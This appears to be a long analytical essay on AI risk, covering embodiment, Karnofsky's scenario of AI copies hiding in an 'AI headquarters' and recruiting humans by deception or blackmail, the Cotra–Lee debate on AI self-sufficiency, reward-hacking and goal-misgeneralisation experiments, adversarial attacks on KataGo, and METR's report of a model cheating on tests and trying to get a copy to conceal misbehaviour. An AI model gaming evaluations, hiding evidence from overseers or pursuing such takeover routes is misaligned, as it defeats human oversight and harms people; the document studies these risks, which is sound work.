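Yann LeCun, who built the convolutional neural network in the 1980s and later ran Meta's AI research, is the best-known critic of learning from text alone. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimates that all the text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision. Much of what the child sees is repetitive, but LeCun thinks it contains a lot of information about how objects behave. Children learn about gravity and motion from it without anyone labeling what they see.

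LeCun also thinks that the way language models are trained does not suit the physical world. A language model predicts the next word by scoring every word in a finite vocabulary, but video has no such list of options. If a camera pans across a room, nobody can predict every pixel that comes into view, and a system that tries to will produce a blurry average. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, converts a scene into an abstract description and predicts the next description. It could predict that a dropped bottle will fall and perhaps splash without predicting each droplet. He left Meta to build these "world models" at his own company, AMI.

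As evidence, LeCun points to technology that is still missing, such as household robots and cars that can drive themselves anywhere. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), an account of the same talk, reports that he granted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless" for real signals such as industrial video.

None of this shows that a machine needs a body. A child who watches a bottle fall is learning through her eyes, and AMI's models learn from recorded video without any limbs. LeCun says they can already spot impossible events on a screen. If he is right, developers need different data and a different training objective, and they could supply both in a data centre. The byte count is also a crude measure, because a learner can get much more out of one collection than out of another of the same size.

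Touch is harder to replace with recordings. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, Rodney Brooks, who has long experience of building robots, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When she tries again with numbed fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, although she can see the match and still has feeling in the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

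Most robots learn without anything comparable. In one common method, a person steers a robot through a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. The person feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson estimates the resulting precision at one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels. Figure and Tesla, two of the best-known American developers of humanoid robots, plan to rely on video of people at work.

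Brooks thinks this misreads why machine learning succeeded elsewhere. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all built on older technology for recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing, so engineers already knew which parts of the signal people need. Nobody has developed an equivalent for touch. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

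One unconvinced reader of Brooks's essay mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and holds down a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing demands. Another reader suggested that robots could use other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks did not object, and said he was arguing only against learning from ordinary cameras. He is therefore arguing against a training method, and he leaves open how soon a better one might arrive.

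Language models are strong evidence against the wider claim that competence needs a body. Brooks admits that nearly everyone, himself included, expected fluent language to require some grounding in experience of the world, and that the models became fluent without it. Leading models now also process images and sound, though LeCun objects that converting pictures into tokens and mixing them with text loses most of the information that matters physically. The skills that Carlsmith considers dangerous are mostly ones that people use at a desk, and a model that cannot perform physical tasks might still be excellent at them. Lack of physical experience matters more when a plan depends on laboratory or factory work, because much of the knowledge that such work requires has never been written down.

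### Whether force requires a body

Timothy B. Lee's *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment* (2023) is subtitled "Software didn't eat the world and AI won't either." Lee, a journalist who has covered robots for years, thinks that anything physical takes longer than people expect. He was writing about jobs, but his reasons also apply to harm.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, Lee's favourite example is the delivery robots of a company called Starship. Six years earlier, he had visited a university campus where these boxes on wheels delivered lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. As far as he could tell, the hardware didn't need a major breakthrough. He suspects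 that reliability, repairs, human maintenance and thin profit margins held the business back.

Applied to harm, this is a much stronger objection than the point that software can't physically attack anyone. A hostile program would need a person, or a machine belonging to someone else, for every physical step of its plan. People ask questions, parts arrive late and equipment breaks, and each delay gives somebody a chance to notice. Suppose a plan has ten physical steps, each with a 90% chance of succeeding without raising the alarm. The whole plan then works about 35% of the time, and a plan with twenty such steps about 12% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why an attack that looks easy could still be likely to fail. People could also enter the buildings that house the program's servers and switch them off.

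The calculation assumes a long plan and a single attempt. Three independent attempts at the ten-step plan would succeed at least once about 72% of the time. In practice, a failed attempt would alert people, so the true figure would probably be lower. The plan could also be shorter, because some harms take only one or two physical steps.

Karnofsky, whose 2012 proposal to build only tools was discussed earlier, took up the objection in a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He asks readers to suppose that AI systems with roughly human skills are cooperating to overthrow humanity, and leaves why they would do so to other essays. The systems have no bodies, but each can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer.

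His argument depends on how many copies of such a system could run at once. Training the system would take far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That equals 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who could attack only over the internet, and thinks everyone would find that alarming. The comparison is persuasive if the copies cooperate and if people give them that much computing power before seeing a problem. He assumes the copies would cooperate, and expects people to provide the computing power because the copies would earn profits.

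To avoid being unplugged, the systems would need to run somewhere people couldn't easily reach. Karnofsky calls such a place an "AI headquarters". Human allies could rent the property and servers in their own names, so the authorities would see nothing unusual. The systems might recruit those allies by deception or blackmail, or by sincerely promising to treat them well afterwards. They could also stay on a company's own servers and falsify what its staff see. Karnofsky describes this part of the essay as necessarily speculative, and says his concern does not depend on any one route.

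Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a shorter list in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare an AI on its owner's servers to a crime boss who runs his business from prison. The AI could pay, blackmail or trick people, or ask them for help. It could do any job that a remote worker or hacker can do. It could take over robots by hacking them or by manipulating the people in charge, unless companies had already connected it to robots themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligent system might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

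| Channel | What has happened | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Paying people | Software agents hire people through online marketplaces | A system builds up its own funds and workforce and keeps them hidden |
| Persuading people | Users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model that flattered them | A system deliberately recruits people who stay loyal to it against other people |
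| Deceiving people | Hundreds turned up for a Halloween parade that did not exist, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to a language model | A deception that holds up while people investigate it |
| Working remotely | Companies use language models to write software | Vast numbers of copies work together against their owners |
| Taking over machines | Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, with people choosing the target | A system seizes fleets of robots or weapons for its own purposes |

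The documented cases are much milder than the conjectures. By Yudkowsky and Soares's account, GPT-4o wasn't trying to gather supporters, and the model behind the parade wasn't trying to draw a crowd. Complaining to a company and walking to a parade also involved little effort or risk, so neither case shows that anyone would commit a crime for a machine. But helpers don't always need to do anything that looks like a crime. Someone could post a package or run a routine laboratory procedure without knowing what it was for. The objection is strongest against plans that require people to knowingly do something terrible, and weaker when each person only has to do an ordinary task.

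Both lists omit the way software most often affects people's lives, which is through people whose job is to act on its output, such as a bank using a loan score or a doctor responding to a sepsis alert. Engineers can also connect a program directly to equipment, as in the missile defence system that worried Bundy. A narrow program can do serious damage in either way, but recruiting allies or hiding money requires a system that understands people. So neither a narrow system nor a general one needs a body to exert force, but the narrow one is limited to the connections that people have given it.

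A body does add some dangers. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized humanoid robot while it is walking. These robots keep their balance with powerful motors, and when one falls, its legs can swing very fast and hit anything near them. Small robots are misleadingly safe, because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass and, by his estimate, needs at least eight times the energy. A full-sized robot could kill someone, but only someone close by.

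### Whether AI systems could outlast people

AI systems that could get people to do things would still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, proposed a milestone based on ending this dependence. People had been arguing about whether AGI already existed, and she wanted a milestone that would be harder to dispute. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

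The definition is demanding. Just to keep running, the systems would have to maintain their power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they could first make their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. They would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, they would need replacements for exhausted materials and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

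A brilliant system with no connection to the mines and power plants would not meet the definition. Cotra considers that a strength of the definition, because she expects chip makers and AI companies to automate their own work as fast as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the necessary abilities existed. She forecasts that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

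In the Asterisk debate, Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen. Cotra and Lee used the same definition, so wording doesn't explain the gap of at least 40 years between their medians.

Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their bad brains than by their bodies. If so, a better model could make existing robots useful without new hardware. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, he says, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force, and no robot has anything like the human hand. Brooks's evidence on sensors supports Lee, while his evidence on the lack of training data partly supports Cotra, since a better learner might overcome that lack. Lee also concedes that perfect hands may not be necessary,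 because cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

The stronger half of Lee's case concerns repair costs. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days, and compares it with a human body that can work for decades. He thinks a world without people would need between 100 million and a billion robots. If 100 million robots each broke down once a week, they would need 5.2 billion repairs a year, compared with 10 million replacements a year if each lasted ten years. Robots could repair one another, but if they broke down weekly, a large part of the workforce would be doing nothing else. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably as production grows, but he doesn't think anyone can predict reliability that way. He points out that Waymo's driverless cars handled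 99% of situations correctly ten years ago and then took a long time to improve on that.

**Tacit knowledge.** Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AI systems on that work, because automating it is profitable. She added that future systems may learn well enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. That second argument depends on abilities, including learning on the job, that she said in January the models lacked.

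**Semiconductor plants.** They also disagreed about whether automating a chip plant is profitable enough for the first answer to hold. Lee supposed that machines already do most of the routine tasks and that people are there for when something breaks. Cotra said that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, added that the United States lacks trained staff for new plants. Lee agreed that more plants would make money, but he wondered whether the real obstacle was expertise that is hard to move between countries. He said he didn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. Collier also asked about the thousands of suppliers further up the chain, where there is less money in automating any single process. Cotra answered that she expects general-purpose robots to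 take over many physical tasks at about the same time, much as language models took over many kinds of writing and coding.

**The number of people still needed.** Cotra proposed a milestone short of full self-sufficiency, in which an AI population runs on millions of robots and about a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its directions. Lee thought this might be possible a decade or more before self-sufficiency, though he hoped nobody would accept it. But he thought it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions. He argued that even if a robot did 99% of the work at a Chilean mine, somebody would have to be there for the remaining 1%, and that telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world would also need people on site. Cotra guesses that AI systems depend on tens of millions of people today, so the two roughly agree on how many are needed now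 but disagree about how fast that number will shrink.

Cotra also considers routes other than robots. She thinks superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves and could replace much heavy industry. Lee allowed that enough clever AI would probably find something eventually, but thought it might take decades. He compared the problem to building a mechanical bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet nobody knows how to make one that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird does. Cotra said it was hard to put the chance of this route very low. Part of her forecast depends on this conjecture.

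### What would change their minds

Collier asked both of them what they would expect to see in the next two or three years. Cotra wanted graphs of how fast robotic hands are improving and how many humanoid robots factories are making. She would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated after the recent progress at Google DeepMind, whose robots can cope with small disturbances in their surroundings. She would also look for automation of any kind doing more of the work of making chips and electricity.

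Lee would look at the number of humanoid robots, their abilities and, above all, their cost and ease of repair. He said a rapid rise in their number would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not amazing. If robotics advanced rapidly but there were still few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people will remain essential, because specialised machines usually need someone to bring them parts or fix them. Cotra gives humanoids less weight and would also count progress in specialised machines.

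By Lee's test, the evidence since then has strengthened Cotra's position. The consultancy Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). The research company Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of that year, according to *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

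The counts are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists totals of 19,100 and more than 22,000 from two research companies, while a Chinese industry group claims over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Companies also disagree about which robots are humanoid. Unitree, which makes two-legged machines, complains that its rival Agibot counts robots on wheels as humanoids. Brooks predicted in his essay that the word's meaning would broaden in this way.

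Few of these robots do the kind of work that self-sufficiency would require. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year. Entertainment took 33.6%, research and the collection of training data 27%, and guiding visitors in public places 19%. Manufacturing took 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, together about 3,900 machines worldwide. By the third quarter, theme parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth, and IT之家 quotes a Counterpoint analyst who says use in factories and warehouses is still at the proof-of-concept stage. These figures don't cover how often the robots break down, which mattered most to Lee.

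Even so, the trend gives some reason to doubt Lee's forecast. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports a projection of 60,000 shipments for 2026 and 500,000 a year by 2030, which implies growth of about 70% a year. If that rate continued, total production would pass 100 million in 2039. If production doubled every year instead, the total would pass 100 million in 2036, the year of Cotra's ten-year forecast. Both dates fall well within the 20 years covered by Lee's forecast of less than 10%. An industry's early growth rates seldom last that long, and Starship's lunch robots are a reason to doubt that these will. But if they did, the number of robots would no longer be the obstacle, and Lee's forecast would depend on hands, repairs and tacit knowledge.

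### What dependence on people protects against

A system whose goals require it to keep running for years has a good reason not to kill the people who run the power stations. Cotra herself points out that AI systems that wiped out humanity before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. While this dependence lasts, it should deter a well-informed system with long-term aims from causing human extinction.

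AI systems' dependence on human workers gives much less protection against harms short of extinction. Suppose the systems need 50 million people, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions. That is about 0.6% of a world population of eight billion, so more than 99% of humanity could die and the systems would still have enough workers, provided the survivors had the right skills and lived in the right places. The systems might not have to kill anyone either. Cotra finds it plausible that they could take over and stay in control while people still did key physical jobs for them. The workers could refuse, but only if they knew whom they were working for and could bear the consequences. Cotra argues that once the systems need only a few thousand people, a small group acting under threat or by choice would be enough.

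As with the off switch, the deterrent also works only on a system whose model of the world includes its dependence on the electricians. The imaginary medicine program knew nothing about power stations, so its need for them would not have stopped it from designing a lethal drug. The same is true of narrow systems generally. Even a system with broad knowledge might disregard the danger if its task ended tomorrow and the power would last until next month, or if it wrongly concluded that it could manage alone.

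An AI system's need for human labour could discourage it from carrying out a plan to harm people, but it does not reduce the risk of misuse or accidents. When a person releases a pathogen that an AI system helped to design, the person makes the decision, not the system, and the pathogen spreads whether or not the system can survive without electricians. A faulty controller can cut power to a town in a storm without having any plan.

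The end of this dependence probably won't be obvious either. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI systems do most of the research, many robots are working, and people still do odd jobs throughout the production chain, but no one knows how replaceable those people are. She would like someone to map the whole chain and track how many people it still needs, and she warns against waiting for clear self-sufficiency before adding safeguards.

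## Experiments with narrow learning systems

The paperclip machine and the medicine-designing program are imaginary, but researchers have built simple learning programs that fail in some of the same ways. Most of these programs play games or choose from a short list of options, so their failures do no damage and are easy to study.

Nearly all of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. The reward is the program's only information about what its designers want.

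### When the reward is wrong

The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives no points for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company's researchers used the score to reward a learning program because they assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it timed its turns to hit each one. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the program still scored 20% more on average than human players.

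OpenAI called this "harmless and amusing" in a game but thought it pointed to a general difficulty. Designers often can't measure what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. OpenAI suggested human feedback as one remedy, since anyone watching the boat would have seen that it wasn't racing.

The following year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed that remedy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), replacing the hand-written reward with people's judgements. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network learns to predict these choices by giving every moment a score, and the program trains to maximise that score. If the clips' scores total R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is e^R₁ / (e^R₁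 + e^R₂). Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also describes a new failure that the method produced. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but instead it moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth. OpenAI didn't report how often the hand fooled the judges.

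The hand misled people without planning to. Training reinforced the movements that evaluators preferred when comparing them, and they preferred movements that blocked their view. The off-switch argument requires a system whose model of the world includes the switch, but this kind of deception requires only an evaluator who makes mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

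### When the reward is right

A better reward would not have helped the coin-collecting agent described earlier. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained it on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent earned 10 points for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was usually next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to that end, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way.

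Langosco and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little of the intended reward and its path is more probable if the agent was pursuing some reward than if it was following a mechanical routine. An agent that got stuck behind a box wouldn't count. They consider goal misgeneralisation more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can bring about much worse results than a clumsy one.

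The coin problem was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study that repeated the experiment, found that an agent could handle coins anywhere if the training coins had been spread across the last fifth of the level. But someone first had to think of moving the coin, because the agent's training record showed no sign of trouble. A little variety isn't always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner. When they began to vary the cheese's position, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

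Another of their games is relevant to instrumental convergence. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and it needed keys to open them. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent usually collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. It gathered keys because doing so had led to reward in training, whereas Omohundro's chess robot gathers resources because it works out that they will help. A narrow program can therefore come to pursue a resource for its own sake without planning, but only if the resource was part of its training.

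### A superhuman program with a blind spot

Go is a good test of whether these failures disappear as programs get better at their jobs, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human and are trained entirely by playing against an opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by a second program trained solely to beat it. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's neural network to predict replies, but it had no access to the network's internal settings.

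An early attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers wrote a rule that prevented this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. When they trained a new attacker against the patched program, it learned a different attack, in which it led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

The ring attack also worked on the unpatched program. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the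 ring.

The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. People can also use the attack without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from records of the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. The extra practice stopped the original attacker, but a newly trained one beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. The second repair was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The final defender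 beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker won 81% of games against it after training with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. In both tests the defender examined 512 positions per move, enough for superhuman play. The third repair used a different type of neural network, which also lost to the ring attack.

The repairs did make attacks harder. When the defender examined 65,536 positions per move, the best attackers won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 version and 42% against the program from the nine-round contest. Wang and colleagues thought that much more of this training might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. Still, the remaining weakness is strange, because people can easily learn to defend against every version of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that practises only against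 copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits this mistake.

KataGo has the goal its designers intended, unlike the boat and the coin agent. Its problem is a gap in a very strong skill, which someone else can exploit. This matters for proposals such as Scientist AI, which rely on a supervisor at least as capable as the agent it watches, because KataGo lost to an attacker that was far less capable by any ordinary measure. An agent that couldn't practise against its supervisor would have a harder task, though. When Wang and colleagues set their attacker against two other superhuman programs without further training, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games.

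### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender system has the narrow job of choosing what to show someone next. It can get more clicks by learning what people like or by changing their tastes into ones that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which training could lead to either strategy.

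The researchers represent each simulated user's taste and each item as directions. An item produces more engagement when its direction more closely matches the user's taste. At each step the recommender offers a selection and the user picks from it, with some randomness. The user's taste then shifts towards what the recommender seems likely to offer in future. The researchers made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

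Carroll and colleagues compared a recommender that learned to maximise engagement at the current step with one that learned to maximise total engagement over time. The long-term recommender moved users' tastes far from where they began and concentrated them in one small region. It scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for the short-term one. When the researchers valued the same choices by users' original tastes, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99, so users of the long-term system were readily choosing things that would originally have been worth nothing to them.

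Some early recommendations led to more engagement later, so training made them more likely, without the program needing any concept of manipulation. Short-term training weakened the effect but did not remove it. The researchers got better results by rewarding the long-term recommender for choices that also suited both users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The recommender's engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score by users' original tastes rose to 6.21.

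Even a program that only predicts clicks can acquire this behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) judged a simulated news recommender only on how accurately it predicted clicks. They compared ordinary training with a scheme that ran 20 copies side by side and regularly replaced the least accurate with duplicates of the most accurate. A copy that happened to make its users more predictable became more accurate later, so it was less likely to be replaced. Users' interests changed faster and further under this scheme, although the measure of success was the same. The extra change appeared only at accuracies above 60%, which suggests that weak predictors couldn't exploit this effect. A classifier can therefore come to influence the world in ways that improve its score, even if nobody gives it a long-term goal.

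These simulations leave out most of what shapes a real person's tastes, such as friends, work and news events. Carroll and colleagues expect real users to change in more complicated ways, partly because of those users' beliefs about the world. They also designed their simulation so that the recommender would benefit from changing users' tastes, which may not be true of every real service. Krueger and colleagues likewise assumed that seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic. The results show that a recommender can learn to change its users when it has an incentive to, but not how much any real recommender does so. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured this.

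### The same failures in general models

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) found that the estimate depended heavily on how it scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

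| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR believed that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. If that is right, the 270-hour figure reflects the cheating more than Sol's ability. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model tested with the same basic set-up, though it warns that the wording of instructions can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

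Sol and the boat-racing program both scored well without doing the task, but the boat program could only drive and hit targets, while Sol knew a great deal about software and tests. METR observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation itself. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

General models can also fail in a way that has no counterpart in a Go program. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had further trained GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, on thousands of examples of code with security flaws that were not disclosed to users. In about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful advice or made claims such as that AI should enslave humans. This effect, which the researchers named emergent misalignment, disappeared when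 the training examples included an innocent reason for the flaws, such as a class on computer security. A later version of the work, published in Nature in 2026, reported the effect in several models and in as many as half of the answers.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage from narrow training was broad but uneven across test questions. The model's internal activity on a question before the training helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards, so the outcome depends partly on the original model. Zhang and colleagues also tried different training schedules, but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

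A Go program trained on bad moves would only play bad Go. A general model has many other abilities that the training could affect, so a company that adapts one to a single job can't assume that a flaw will stay within that job. But the evidence here consists of answers to questions. A model that answers that AI should rule people has not acted to bring that about, and might not be able to.

### Whether a bug in a game is evidence about catastrophe

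These experiments can be read as showing that narrow and general systems fail by the same mechanism and differ only in how much they can affect. Training favours whatever raises the score. The boat exploited a lagoon, the recommender exploited people's tastes, and Sol exploited a set of hidden tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws this connection by citing the boat race as an example of specification gaming and investigating how such behaviour could develop into something more concerning in language models.

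The opposing view is that a bug in a game is not evidence about catastrophe. The boat couldn't leave the game, its designers noticed the problem, and they could simply change the reward. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to the paperclip story fits this case well, because the designers found the flaw in a small task. Researchers also arranged some of the failures by putting the coin in the same place every time and by designing simulated users so that the system gained from changing their tastes.

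The boat and the grasping hand are better evidence on this last point because nobody set out to produce those failures. However, people are much more likely to write about failures like these than about a program that learned to race normally.

The experiments show that a system can pursue the wrong objective without general competence, a body or long-term planning. They also give little reason to hope that greater skill alone will solve the problem. KataGo was superhuman and still had its blind spot, and the more accurate click predictors changed their users most. Sceptics can fairly answer that the coin agent needed only slightly more varied training, but that repair depended on knowing what to vary.

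The game experiments don't show which of the two readings is right about loss of control. None of the game programs had a chance to resist correction, because none could affect its own training or prevent anyone from switching it off. To distinguish the readings, researchers could keep the same flaw in the reward, give the system more knowledge and access, and see whether it began to interfere with the people overseeing it. Sol's cheating is closer to such a test, but Sol differs from the boat program in too many ways to isolate the cause. METR thinks limited capability does more than good alignment to prevent current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control.

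METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR says external testing before release can't rule this out. Narrow programs hardly raise this problem. The robot hand fooled its judges in one particular way, and adding some white lines stopped it. A model that can reason about how people are testing it might find another way to fool them.

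## Experiments with specialised biology and chemistry models

Some narrow programs propose drug molecules, proteins and whole viral genomes. A single output from one of these could affect a great many people, whereas a blind spot in a Go program only loses somebody a game. *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, argues that narrow expertise in a dangerous field is enough to cause a disaster. A malicious expert who wanted a new biological weapon would need only a model with powerful biological abilities, not AGI. The article predicts that, because AI progress has been so uneven, the first harms to whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else.

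Transformer treats loss of control as a problem that depends on AGI, a stricter view than Carlsmith's. Transformer's own argument is about misuse. As with the hacking program discussed earlier, people can supply whatever the model lacks, including goals and a body. That logic is hard to dispute, but there is disagreement over how much a model adds to what an expert could already do, and how much work remains after the model has given its answer.

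### Wider access and worse weapons

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished two kinds of AI that could make biology more dangerous. Large language models can explain existing knowledge to non-experts, so they may allow more people to cause harms that experts already can. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and help design new proteins or other biological agents. They mainly help experts, and may allow them to cause worse harm than they can now.

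Sandbrink illustrates the risk from chatbots with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. One suggested reason for the failure is that its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, didn't appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A chatbot could have explained this to him, though the cult had other problems and might have failed anyway.

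His argument about design tools is more speculative. Some biologists think natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and causing severe disease. If so, a design tool might help someone overcome it and create a pathogen more dangerous than nature would produce. More predictable weapons might also appeal to governments. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they could have harmed its own troops.

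If both kinds of AI improve, more people could reach the higher level of harm. Sandbrink said in 2023 that most of this was still conjecture and called for studies comparing AI with an ordinary internet search.

### What design models have produced

In the best-known experiment with a chemistry model, in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and two colleagues used a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules instead of medicines. It proposed about 40,000 in under six hours, and the researchers made none of them.

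Unlike the imaginary medicine designer discussed earlier, this program produced dangerous proposals because people asked for them. The program had no intentions, so a safeguard that relied on its good intentions could not have worked.

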